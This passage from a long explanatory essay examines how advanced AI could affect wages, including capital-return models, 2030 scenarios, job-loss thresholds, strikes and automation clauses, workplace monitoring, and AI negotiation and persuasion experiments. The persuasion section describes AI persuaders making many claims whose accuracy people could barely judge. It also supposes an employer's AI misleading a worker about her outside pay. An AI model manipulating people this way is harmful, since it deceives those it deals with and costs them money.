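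If factories built enough tractors, the rent would fall to the cost of making and maintaining one, and the farmer could afford it again. But they would build that many only if investors accepted the usual return on tractors. If money invested in AI earned 50% a year, nobody would build a tractor for the farmer unless she paid enough to give them 50% too. So the disagreement is about whether the return on capital stays high as capital accumulates.

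Trammell has a model in which it does. Capital works either alone, as K₁, or alongside people, as K₂:

Y = aK₁ + K₂^κ × (bL)^(1−κ).

Owners move capital between the two uses until both earn the same return. Capital that works alone always earns a, so capital that works with people must earn a too. Suppose that κ is 0.4 and that AI factories become eight times as productive, so a grows eightfold. Owners then leave only the most profitable thirty-second of the old K₂ with people, and the wage falls to a quarter of its old level, though total output can rise sharply at the same time.

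This model has constant returns and imperfect substitutes, and in Trammell's table wages rise under that combination. The table assumes a single kind of capital, an assumption he thinks people trained in economics are especially likely to forget. Wages also depend on b, the productivity of human labour. With these numbers, b would have to rise fourfold to offset the eightfold rise in a, so wages fall if b's growth rate is less than two thirds of a's.

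A farmer who owns her tractor and field would gain by renting them out, just as landowners would gain by selling to AI companies. The argument is therefore a warning mainly for people who own nothing they could rent to an AI.

### Scenarios to 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues), which models the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, with 62.4% of workers) and all others, such as electricians and cleaners. In the model, AI does only cognitive work.

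The assumptions and the effect on GDP (total output) by 2030 are as follows.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every ten that AI takes over | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
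| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives AI's share of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share is 30% in 2030, which is almost half of cognitive work. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 1.4%, so the extreme scenario requires AI's share to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the economy is growing by 15.4% a year by then and that overall unemployment is 11.9%. Owners of capital receive 81% more income than they would without AI, while workers as a group receive almost the same. According to the site, a transfer of about 9% of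 GDP could compensate the cognitive workers, but nobody has redistributed income on that scale for this purpose.

Korinek and colleagues expect the average wage to rise in all three scenarios because they assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital leads investors to supply 3% more of it. In the substantial scenario, AI's productivity gains would raise the average wage by about 5.5% if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return. But new capital takes time to build, so capital owners keep part of the gains as a higher return, and the average wage rises by only 1.9%. By a formula in the paper, the average wage would fall if a 1% rise in the return led investors to supply less than about 1.3% more capital.

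Korinek and colleagues assume that in the long run, investors build new capital until the return is back to normal, and workers get all the gains. In Trammell's model with two kinds of capital, the return instead stays at whatever AI earns on its own, which draws capital away from people. Both models are internally consistent, but they differ on whether AI still needs people. In the Anthropic model, capital cannot do an electrician's job and customers cannot easily do without electricians, so more AI makes electricians more valuable. In Trammell's, capital can earn its full return without human help.

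Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. This shows what the public expects but is poor evidence about what will happen. So far AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly small, which would fit the modest scenario or the early stages of the extreme one. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

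None of the three scenarios is about superintelligence. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They do not separate compute from other capital or let AI research make AI better at replacing workers. Even in the extreme scenario, people do more than half of cognitive work and all physical work. The 34% rise in electricians' pay depends on this. If robots could do electricians' work too, the cost of a robot and its compute would cap their wages, just as the cost of compute caps accountants' wages.

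## Does it matter how much more capable than people the AI is?

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, once compute does some of every essential kind of work, making AI ten times as efficient does not change wages. Warnings about superintelligence usually assume instead that workers do worse the further AI gets ahead of people. Restrepo's result depends on assumptions about demand, compute and land. In one model with different assumptions, some people's pay falls by nine tenths as AI improves.

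### Why a tenfold improvement can leave wages alone

In the version of Restrepo's model where all work is essential, a person's hourly wage is c × p, where c is the compute needed to replace her for an hour and p is the price of compute. If better software makes AI ten times as efficient at every task, replacing her takes only c/10. But each unit of compute also produces ten times as much, so firms will pay ten times as much for it. Her wage is then (c/10) × 10p, which is still c × p.

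This result follows from Restrepo's equations, though he does not state it. AI's contribution to a task is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute it needs, so a tenfold gain in efficiency has exactly the same effect as ten times as many computers.

In the delivered-meals economy, a meal took 5 units of compute (4 for the cooking and 1 for the delivery), and a cook earned 0.8 meals an hour. After the tenfold improvement in software, a meal takes half a unit, so a unit is worth 2 meals. An hour of cooking now saves 0.4 units, which are worth 0.8 meals, so the cook's wage is unchanged. With 1,000 units of compute, output rises from 208 meals to 2,008, the same as it would with 10,000 units and the old software.

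The cook can buy as many meals as before, but an hour's pay now buys 0.4 units of compute instead of 4. That matters if she wants to run AI herself or outbid the owners of compute for something scarce, such as a flat in the city centre.

Uneven progress does change pay. Suppose that each person can do only one of the two jobs.

| AI becomes ten times as efficient at | Cook's hourly pay, in meals | Driver's hourly pay, in meals |
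|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| both jobs | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| cooking only | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| delivery only | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two hourly wages always add up to one meal, because an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery make one. A worker loses when AI improves faster at her job than at the other one, and gains when it improves faster at the other. If people can switch jobs, they earn at least half a meal an hour, the same as before AI. They earn exactly half only if AI is equally far ahead of people at both jobs, whether it is twice as good or a million times.

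### What breaks the result

The price of compute rises tenfold only if people want the extra output. Suppose nobody wants more than 500 meals in total. Before the improvement, 1,000 units of compute could make only 208 meals, so compute was scarce. Afterwards, 250 units can make all 500, and most of the computers stand idle. Their owners compete to rent them out until the price is almost nothing, and the cook's pay collapses because the compute she saves is nearly worthless. This could easily happen in one industry, but it would happen across a whole economy only if people ran out of uses for compute.

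The result also fails if the price of compute stays fixed while AI improves. The cap on pay then falls as fast as AI becomes more efficient, as when the accountant's dropped from $6 to 75 cents. A fixed price is reasonable to assume for a single industry, which buys too little compute to affect the price. It is much harder to justify for the whole economy, because if every unit of compute became ten times as useful, buyers would bid up its price until chip makers caught up with demand.

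Because land is scarce, the size of the gap matters, but wages fall slowly as it grows. Once AI does nearly all the work, making it more efficient has the same effect as adding AI workers. In the Cobb-Douglas example, a thousandfold improvement would therefore only halve wages if capital kept pace, though people who spend most of their income on land would suffer much sooner.

### Competence and coordination

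Imas and colleagues divide the gap between AI and people into competence and coordination, assuming a fixed price of compute and a market that can become saturated. Competence is how well an AI or a person does the tasks themselves, and coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Doubling competence doubles output per worker at every firm size but does not change which size is best. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. In their example, the best size is 1.75/(1 − z) − 1, where z is the average coordination score, so a firm whose members score 0.75 should have six members. At a score of 1 or more, there is no best size.

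Their fourteen workers are twelve specialists and two coordinators. The specialists are six coders and six writers like those in the mosaic intelligence example, and they score 0.75 at coordination. The coordinators score 1 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. Prices and wages are in units of the cost of hiring one AI copy. Firms can sell to a large market, which takes any amount at a price of 0.30 a unit, or a small one, where nobody will pay anything for units beyond the first 200. A person's outside option, staying out of work, is worth 0.25.

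Before AI arrives, pay depends heavily on who else is available to work with. If the economy had only the six coders, each would earn 1.49. When the writers join them, the coders' pay rises to 4.13, although they are no better at coding. Adding the two coordinators raises the specialists' pay to 4.15, and the coordinators earn 2.41.

Imas and colleagues then introduce AI at four levels. At the level they call minimal AGI, the AI matches the average person at both the tasks and coordination. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but firms can copy the AI as often as they like, which lowers the price of what everyone makes. Specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30.

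Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than minimal AGI. The specialists move to the small market and earn 0.39, while the coordinators work with AI in the large market and earn 0.48. The coordinators now earn more because better coordination raises the output of every AI copy around them, and each copy produces much more than a person used to.

These wages fall much more than the workers' ability to buy what AI produces, because the price of a unit in the large market also falls, to an AI firm's cost of making it. That cost is 0.20 with minimal AGI and, by the paper's formula, less than 0.038 with supercompetent AI.

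| | Price of a unit in the large market | Specialist's pay | Units it buys | Coordinator's pay | Units it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.30 | 4.15 | 13.8 | 2.41 | 8.0 |
| Minimal AGI | 0.20 | 2.90 | 14.3 | 1.30 | 6.4 |
| Supercompetent AI | under 0.038 | 0.39 | over 10 | 0.48 | over 12 |

A coordinator who spent her whole income on this product would be better off with supercompetent AI than with no AI. Restrepo's cook also earns much less when her pay is measured in compute. The two models differ on the prices of everything else a worker buys. In the example by Imas and colleagues, other goods keep their price relative to compute, so a specialist who spends most of her pay on rent loses about nine tenths of her income.

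Supercooperative AI has only modest task skills, but its coordination score is above 1. One giant AI firm takes over the large market. The specialists keep their jobs in the small market, where a firm cannot grow large enough to gain much from its size. Some coordinators become unemployed because the AI can now do the work they did for it. At the threshold of superintelligence, AI is better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination, and its coordination score is above 1. Specialists still find work in the small market, but the coordinators lose their jobs and get only the outside option of 0.25.

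The coordinators were the better-paid group when AI was merely very competent, so they could not judge whether they were safe from a single measure of how far AI was ahead of people. Ord's estimates suggest that today's agents are still well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues think such estimates understate what AI teams are worth, because they leave out the value of finishing sooner.

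### The point at which people lose their jobs

Imas and colleagues also derive a condition for when people lose their jobs, in a version of the model where one type of worker divides her time between many tasks. No firm employs people if

R + (z_H − z_AI) × ln(1 + m) ≤ w / r.

R is a person's output relative to the AI's, in the task where she compares best. The scores z_H and z_AI measure how well a person and the AI coordinate, and m is the best size for an all-AI firm. On the right side, w is the person's outside option and r is the price of an AI copy. The left side times r is the most that an all-AI firm would pay her.

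In one of their examples, AI is twice as productive as people at all 100 tasks, so R is 0.5. The outside option is 0.6 and a copy costs 1. On task skills alone, no firm would hire a person. But people score 0.95 at coordination, and if the AI scores 0.80, that advantage adds 0.14. The left side is then 0.64, so firms still employ people. The advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at coordination. By the formula, people lose their jobs when the AI's score reaches about 0.88, which is still below their 0.95.

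If the AI with a score of 0.80 becomes twice as productive again, R falls to 0.25 and the left side to 0.39. If a copy still costs 1, people lose their jobs, because 0.39 is less than 0.6. If the price of a copy also doubles, the right side falls to 0.3 and people keep their jobs. Firms would then pay up to 0.77 for a person, up from 0.64, because her coordination now helps more productive machines. So whether the size of the gap matters depends largely on whether the price of compute rises with what compute can do.

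Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In two further examples, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. In the first, AI's coordination score is 0.96 and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI starts with the equivalent of 4.58 specialists and gradually replaces them, until none are left when AI's skill reaches about 3.3. In the second, AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once.

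At that point, by their formula, a specialist in a balanced team produces 13.8 units and an AI copy produces 13.7. At a coordination score of 0.86, the copy produces about 14.0. A lead of 2% removes every job, because firms can hire unlimited copies at a price equal to the workers' outside option. In both examples, the AI's task skills are below the 5 that a coder and a writer reach together. The specialists lose their jobs because the AI copies coordinate better. In the model, a larger gap does them no further harm once they are out of work.

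Imas and colleagues do not model employment beyond the threshold of superintelligence, but their condition gives some idea of what would happen if the price of compute stayed fixed. R would shrink towards zero, people would have no coordination advantage to make up for it, and eventually no one with a worthwhile outside option would have a job. This would not follow if the price of compute rose as fast as its productivity. The specialists' jobs in the small market are therefore weak evidence about what a far more capable AI would do.

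### Overtaken or far behind

People can lose more from an AI that has just caught up with them than from one that is far ahead. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes a person's knowledge as the share of problems she can solve alone. People with less knowledge become workers, who take on problems and ask for help when stuck, and people with more become solvers, who answer their questions. Answering takes time, so solvers can help more workers if the workers know more and ask less.

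AI agents can do either job, and all of them have the same knowledge. There are so many that some must work alone, so the price of an agent equals the share of problems it solves. If solving a problem is worth 1, an agent that solves 85% of problems costs 0.85. In Ide and Talamàs's model, too, the price of compute therefore rises as AI gets better.

Their formulas give the following wages if people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem.

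| Share of problems a person solves alone | Pay without AI | Pay when AI solves 42.5% | Pay when AI solves 85% | Pay when AI solves 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A person who can solve 85% of problems gains from an AI that knows much less than she does, because she can help many AI workers with problems they cannot solve. When the AI reaches her level, firms can replace her for 0.85, so she earns only that. Her earnings recover a little when the AI gets further ahead, because it can then help her with some of the problems she cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs prove that a person whose knowledge equals the AI's always loses, and that those who gain are always at the top or bottom of the knowledge scale.

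The expert who can solve every problem earns 2.00 whether the AI solves 42.5% of problems, 99%, or anything in between. At 42.5%, she can help about three and a half AI agents and gains 0.575 from each. At 99%, she can help 200 agents but gains only 0.01 from each, since they rarely need her. If the AI reaches 100%, nobody needs her help and an agent is as good as she is, so her pay drops from 2.00 to 1, which is less than she earned before AI.

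The scale in this model ends at the problems that the most knowledgeable person can solve, so it cannot represent Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which would also solve problems that no person could. The model also assumes that there are always more problems worth working on than people and AI have time for. In an extension where compute exceeds the available work, only people who know more than the AI still have jobs.

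Measuring knowledge on a single scale is a simplification too. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), the same two economists let the AI know more than people in one field and less in another, so that a team of both can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Suppose a case needs both law and engineering. The AI can handle the law in 90% of cases and the engineering in 40%, and a person can handle 30% and 80%. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the AI solves 36% of cases alone, the person solves 24%, and together they solve 72%. If the AI improves to handle the law in 99% of cases, the person becomes more valuable, because she now raises its success rate by 40 percentage points instead of 36. If the AI instead improves to handle the engineering in more than 80% of cases, she adds nothing.

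### Small leads when copies are cheap

In some markets, being slightly better than the competition can be enough to take nearly all the customers, and a larger lead adds little. Economists call these superstar markets. Someone who writes a language-learning app 98% as good as the best one may sell almost nothing, because everybody can download the best one. But a hairdresser who is 98% as good as the best in town keeps most of her customers, because the best hairdresser has no free appointments.

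AI could turn some services into superstar markets. The best human tutor in a city might teach thirty pupils, which leaves plenty of work for other tutors. The best AI tutor can teach every pupil, with enough compute. Human tutors might then lose their pupils to an AI that was only a little better, although some would still find work because customers disagree about which tutor is best or want a person.

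The same logic applies even more strongly between AI models. Ide and Talamàs find that if several models need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the best one. If one model solves 90% of problems and another solves 88%, firms run only the first because it earns more on the same computers. Firms use a weaker model only if it needs much less compute.

People are in a better position than the second-best AI model. The computers that run that model could run the best one instead, but a person's time can't be used to run a stronger worker. People are therefore worth hiring at some wage, though perhaps not one they could live on.

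### Where more intelligence adds little

In some jobs, extra intelligence can improve the results only slightly. Suppose a payroll clerk makes a mistake in 1% of 1,000 payments a month, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. Her mistakes cost $500 a month. An AI with a tenth of her error rate saves $450 of that. Another tenfold cut in errors saves only $45 more, and a third saves $4.50. Similarly, nearly every game of correspondence chess is now a draw, so a better engine has little room to improve the results.

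For a job like the clerk's, firms would use the cheapest model that is good enough, so her pay depends on how much compute that model needs and on the price of compute. A far more intelligent model used for other work might even help her. For example, if it made compute very valuable for designing drugs, the price of compute would rise, and the small model that could replace her would cost more to run. The same thing happened to the cook when AI improved only at delivery. The benefit disappears if engineers learn to run the small model on much less compute, which they can do without making any AI more intelligent.

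### When AI directs human hands

An AI could be far better than people at planning physical work while there were still too few robots to carry out its plans. It would then have to advise the people doing the work. Ide and Talamàs study a similar situation in office work, where AI can answer questions but cannot take on problems itself. In their model, some compute is always idle, so advice is free, and competition between firms passes the whole benefit to workers.

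With the same numbers as before, an AI that solves 85% of problems and can only advise raises the pay of someone who solves none from 0.36 to 0.85. Someone who solves 30% on her own also earns 0.85, up from 0.50. The difference in their knowledge no longer affects their pay, since the AI supplies what either lacks. Someone who can solve 85% by herself earns about 0.91, down from 1.00, because workers with less knowledge no longer need people like her.

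If the same held for physical work, an untrained person with an AI in her headset might earn nearly as much as an electrician with twenty years' experience. She would earn much more than she does now, and the electrician might earn less. The comparison is imperfect, because an electrician's skill is partly manual, and spoken advice cannot quickly teach someone to bend a pipe or feel that a screw is too tight.

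The pay of both would depend on the price of robots. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, works for 15,000 hours and needs $2 an hour for power and repairs. It then costs $6 an hour to own and run. If it takes two hours to do what a person does in one, replacing an hour of her work costs $12. But while robots are scarce, their owners can charge much more. If they charge $40 an hour, replacing an hour of her work would cost $80. As factories built more robots, the cap on her hourly pay would fall from $80 towards $12.

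A more capable AI could raise or lower this cap. It could produce more designs worth building, which would increase demand for people to do physical work, but it could also help factories build robots sooner, which would shorten the time people were needed. Once there were enough robots, the AI would no longer be limited to giving advice. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, the pay of the person who can solve no problems alone then falls from 0.85 to 0.43, even though the AI still solves 85% of problems.

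## Could people bargain with a far more capable party?

When many employers compete for the same workers, wages depend little on how well anyone negotiates. Bargaining matters when a worker and an employer would both gain from a deal and neither could easily find an equally good one elsewhere. A far more capable AI could hurt such a worker by doing her job, which would shrink the gains to bargain over, and by negotiating for her employer, which might reduce her share of them.

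### What there is to divide

Suppose a worker adds $40 an hour to her employer's income and could earn $10 an hour elsewhere. Any wage between $10 and $40 makes both of them better off than no deal, so they have $30 to divide. If they split it equally, she earns $25.

If a machine can do her work for $25 an hour, the employer won't pay her more than that. The other job pays $10, so only $15 is left to divide, and an equal split gives her $17.50. If the machine costs $12, they have $2 to divide and she earns $11. If it costs less than $10, no wage suits them both, and she takes the other job.

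Now suppose the employer's negotiator is good enough to cut her share of the gain from half to a fifth. With the $25 machine, her wage falls from $17.50 to $13.

| Cost of the machine per hour | Amount to divide | Wage if she gets half | Wage if she gets a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $30 | $25.00 | $16.00 |
| $25 | $15 | $17.50 | $13.00 |
| $12 | $2 | $11.00 | $10.40 |
| Under $10 | Nothing | No deal | No deal |

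Negotiating skill matters less as the machine gets cheaper. Getting half of the gains from the deal instead of a fifth raises the worker's pay by $9 an hour when there is no machine, but by only 60 cents when the machine costs $12 an hour. Even the best negotiator could not get her more than the machine costs.

Her alternative job protects her from being bargained below $10, however clever the employer's AI is, as long as she knows about that job and can take it. But the other employer might start using the same machine. If her alternative then fell to $4, she and her first employer could make a deal again even with a machine that costs $8, and she would earn $6.

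An AI negotiator could get a bigger share without being clever. In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and the side that loses less by waiting gets more. If offers follow each other quickly and a worker discounts delayed money at four times her employer's rate, she gets a fifth of the money they are dividing. Someone with rent due on Friday is already in roughly this position, even if the employer's negotiator is a person of ordinary ability.

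Rival employers would bid up a worker's wage no matter how well any of them negotiated. A far better negotiator is therefore most dangerous to people who have only one possible employer or can't compare offers.

### Why strikes work

A strike works when the employer loses output that nothing else can supply. In the example without a machine, the employer makes $15 an hour from each worker after paying her wage, and loses all of it while she is on strike. If the employer can switch to the $25 machine, it loses only $7.50 an hour. With the $12 machine, it loses $1 an hour while each striker loses her whole wage of $11, so the employer could wait for months.

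Strikers also do more damage together than separately. One dockworker who stays home does a port very little harm, because colleagues can cover for her. In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts walked out together for three days. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the strike shut down container shipping there. The dockworkers went back after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025).

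How soon AI could weaken a strike depends on the kind of work. A port operator needs years to build automated cranes, so it can't replace strikers during a dispute. An insurance company whose claims staff walk out could rent computing power the same afternoon, if the AI were good enough. The staff would have much less bargaining power even if the company had never used the AI, because both sides would know that it could replace them.

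Partial automation can instead strengthen the bargaining position of the workers who remain. Suppose a port that needs 1,000 workers automates until it needs only 100 technicians, and no cargo can move without them. A strike by the technicians would stop as much cargo as a strike by all 1,000 workers did before, so each striker would have about ten times the leverage. Dockworkers on the US West Coast seem to have anticipated this. Their contract, quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), gives their union the maintenance and repair of all present and future cargo-handling equipment. That leverage would last until machines could also do the repairs.

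### Contracts that limit automation

Workers who are still hard to replace can use their bargaining power to slow their replacement. In January 2025, East and Gulf Coast dockworkers reached an agreement that gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology. According to Fortune's source, it also requires ports to hire new workers when they do so and rules out full automation. The previous contract had already barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing levels (Fortune, 2024).

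In the example, such a clause raises the cost of replacing a worker to $32, because an employer who installs a $12 machine must also hire someone at $20. The West Coast contract does something similar for the workers themselves, by guaranteeing a weekly income to eligible registered dockworkers who cannot get full-time work, including those who lose work to technology.

An automation clause also helps keep future strikes effective, because a port without a fully automated terminal can't operate while its workers are out. But the East Coast contract expires on 30 September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and the dockworkers will then have to renew the clause with whatever power they have left. If robots could do most of the work at a reasonable price by then, employers would have a strong reason to sit out a long strike to get rid of the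 clause.

Clauses in a union contract bind only the employers who sign it. This is a small problem for dockworkers, because most cargo for the eastern United States has to land on that coast. It is a bigger problem for screenwriters, because a studio that never signed their contract can make a film with AI and sell it to the same audience.

Hollywood's writers won their first rules on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, according to Rutgers. The successor contract keeps those rules and runs until May 2030. It also requires studios to give the writers' union written notice if they license writers' work to train AI, Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reports. The union also wanted payment for that use, but the studios refused, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

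Several other disputes in 2026 involved AI. Nearly 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January, and the last of them returned after 41 days with their first contractual safeguards against AI and a raise of more than 12% over three years. This account comes from *New York nurses win after 41 days of strike action!*, published by the Workers Revolutionary Party, a left-wing party that sides with the strikers. Hospitals cannot run their wards on software, so the nurses had the same kind of leverage as the dockworkers.

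Journalists have found it harder to win protection against AI. Staff at the investigative newsroom ProPublica walked out after 28 months of talks, partly because management would not rule out replacing jobs with AI. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company would not "make promises we can't responsibly keep" (Scott, *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*). More than 300 employees of the news network MS NOW threatened to strike when their contract expired on 3 December. Over 84% of members had signed a strike pledge, and their demands included protection against AI layoffs (Common Dreams, *MS NOW Workers Set to Strike Amid Contract Fight*, 2026).

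At Yale University, clerical and technical workers say that management introduced an AI tool, part of a $150 million investment, without the 90 days' notice their contract requires. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) quotes a library assistant who says the new systems compete directly with her work. But an assistant in the physics department said that AI tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work of clerical staff. If a university's software makes more work for its staff, the university could not use it to outlast their strike.

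These disputes show that workers can still get something in return for agreeing to automation, at least where they are organised. But the disputes are poor evidence about superintelligence, because in every case the employer still needs most of the workers it is bargaining with.

### Cheap monitoring

Employers also have reasons to pay well that don't depend on anyone's bargaining power. For example, they often cannot see how hard people work, so they pay above the going rate to make losing the job painful. Economists call this an efficiency wage.

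Suppose slacking off is worth $200 a week to an office worker, and each week she does it, her manager has a 2% chance of noticing and firing her. She will avoid slacking off only if losing the job would cost her at least $10,000. If she would need 50 weeks to find an equally good job, this one has to pay $200 a week more than she would get while looking, or $5 an hour more for a 40-hour week.

An AI that reviewed recordings of her screen might have a 50% chance of noticing. A premium of $8 a week, or 20 cents an hour, would then be enough for the threat of dismissal to work. Her employer could cut her pay by nearly $5 an hour, even though she produced just as much and was no easier to replace with a machine. This only requires AI that is cheap and reasonably observant, and AI may be both long before it can do her job.

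Bad monitoring would save much less. She keeps working because slacking raises her risk of dismissal. If the software also accused hard-working staff 40% of the time, slacking would raise that risk by only ten percentage points, and the premium would have to be $40 a week. Screen recordings are also poor evidence of some kinds of effort. They can show that a building surveyor typed all day, but hardly whether she inspected the roof properly.

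Employers who pay well to attract better applicants, or to stop experienced people from leaving, would still have reason to do so. But monitoring could also weaken workers, who may be reluctant to organise a strike through messages they know software reads. Some unions have begun to bargain over monitoring. US refinery workers, whose contract for nearly 30,000 people expired in January 2026, sought clauses barring AI from displacing, monitoring or automatically disciplining them, according to ZNetwork's *One Battle After Another*.

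### When one side negotiates better

Experiments on unequal negotiators have mostly matched AI models against each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Only the seller's model knew the product's estimated wholesale cost. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

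When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, negotiated against itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. A much weaker buyer, GPT-3.5, got 3.0% from the same seller and paid about 2% more. Weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average than a strong seller, and GPT-3.5 took in 14% less.

The weak buyer got only half the discount that a strong one would have obtained. The difference was 2% of the price, which would be $8,000 on a $400,000 house.

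The weaker models often lost money through simple mistakes. Some buyers told the seller their budget early on, despite instructions not to. The sellers then based their offers on that budget, sometimes going above the listed price, and the buyers accepted. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, agreed to a price above its user's limit in about 12% of cases. A careful person would keep her limit to herself and stick to it, so the results may overstate what a stronger party could gain from her.

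That study had no real buyers or sellers, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did. Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then the agents bargained for them without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

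The company also ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller around 12% to 13% of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

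Estimates for the same item are a fairer measure than the write-up's more dramatic-looking comparison of average prices. The average was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, but different items changed hands in the two groups.

The employees with the weaker agent do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run when they ranked the results without knowing which was which. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. A difference of $2.50 on a secondhand lamp is easy to miss. People might pay more attention to a salary, but they would usually have nothing to compare it with, whereas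 Anthropic showed its employees four versions of the same market.

In Anthropic's experiment, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to what people paid or received. If this held more widely, a person could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Anthropic points out that a 2025 study by other researchers did find that prompts affect results. The participants in Anthropic's experiment were also colleagues trading small things in a friendly market.

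### Persuasion

A better negotiator may also be better at changing the other side's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nearly 19,000 conversations. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

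The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers with a median experience of about 10,000 conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much agreement shifted compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

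| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement afterward was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

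The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to about the same message length and speed as theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and accuracy seemed to matter little, because participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

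In a separate experiment, an AI and 18 canvassers asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The donation experiment had no measurable effect on responses to a second request four and a half months later. This fading is more reassuring about elections than about contracts, because a person who signs a bad contract is still bound by it after changing her mind.

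Persuading someone about a policy is also easier than persuading her to give up her own money. The participants were paid volunteers writing to strangers, and most had little at stake. The danger in pay talks would be narrower. Suppose the employer with the $25 machine faces a worker who could earn $16 elsewhere. An equal split would give her $20.50. If the employer's AI convinces her that nobody else would pay more than $10, she may accept $17.50 and think it fair.

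The study also suggests that workers could remove most of the advantage the AI had in these experiments by taking the offer home, reading it slowly and asking a colleague what the other firm pays. Unions could insist on written offers of limited length and a week to reply. It is unknown whether these defences would be enough against a superintelligence, which might be able to persuade people in only 50 words.

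### Sending an agent of one's own

People could use AI agents to negotiate for them, which might leave many better represented than they are now. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain much about how firms are organised. AI agents could make these costs much lower.

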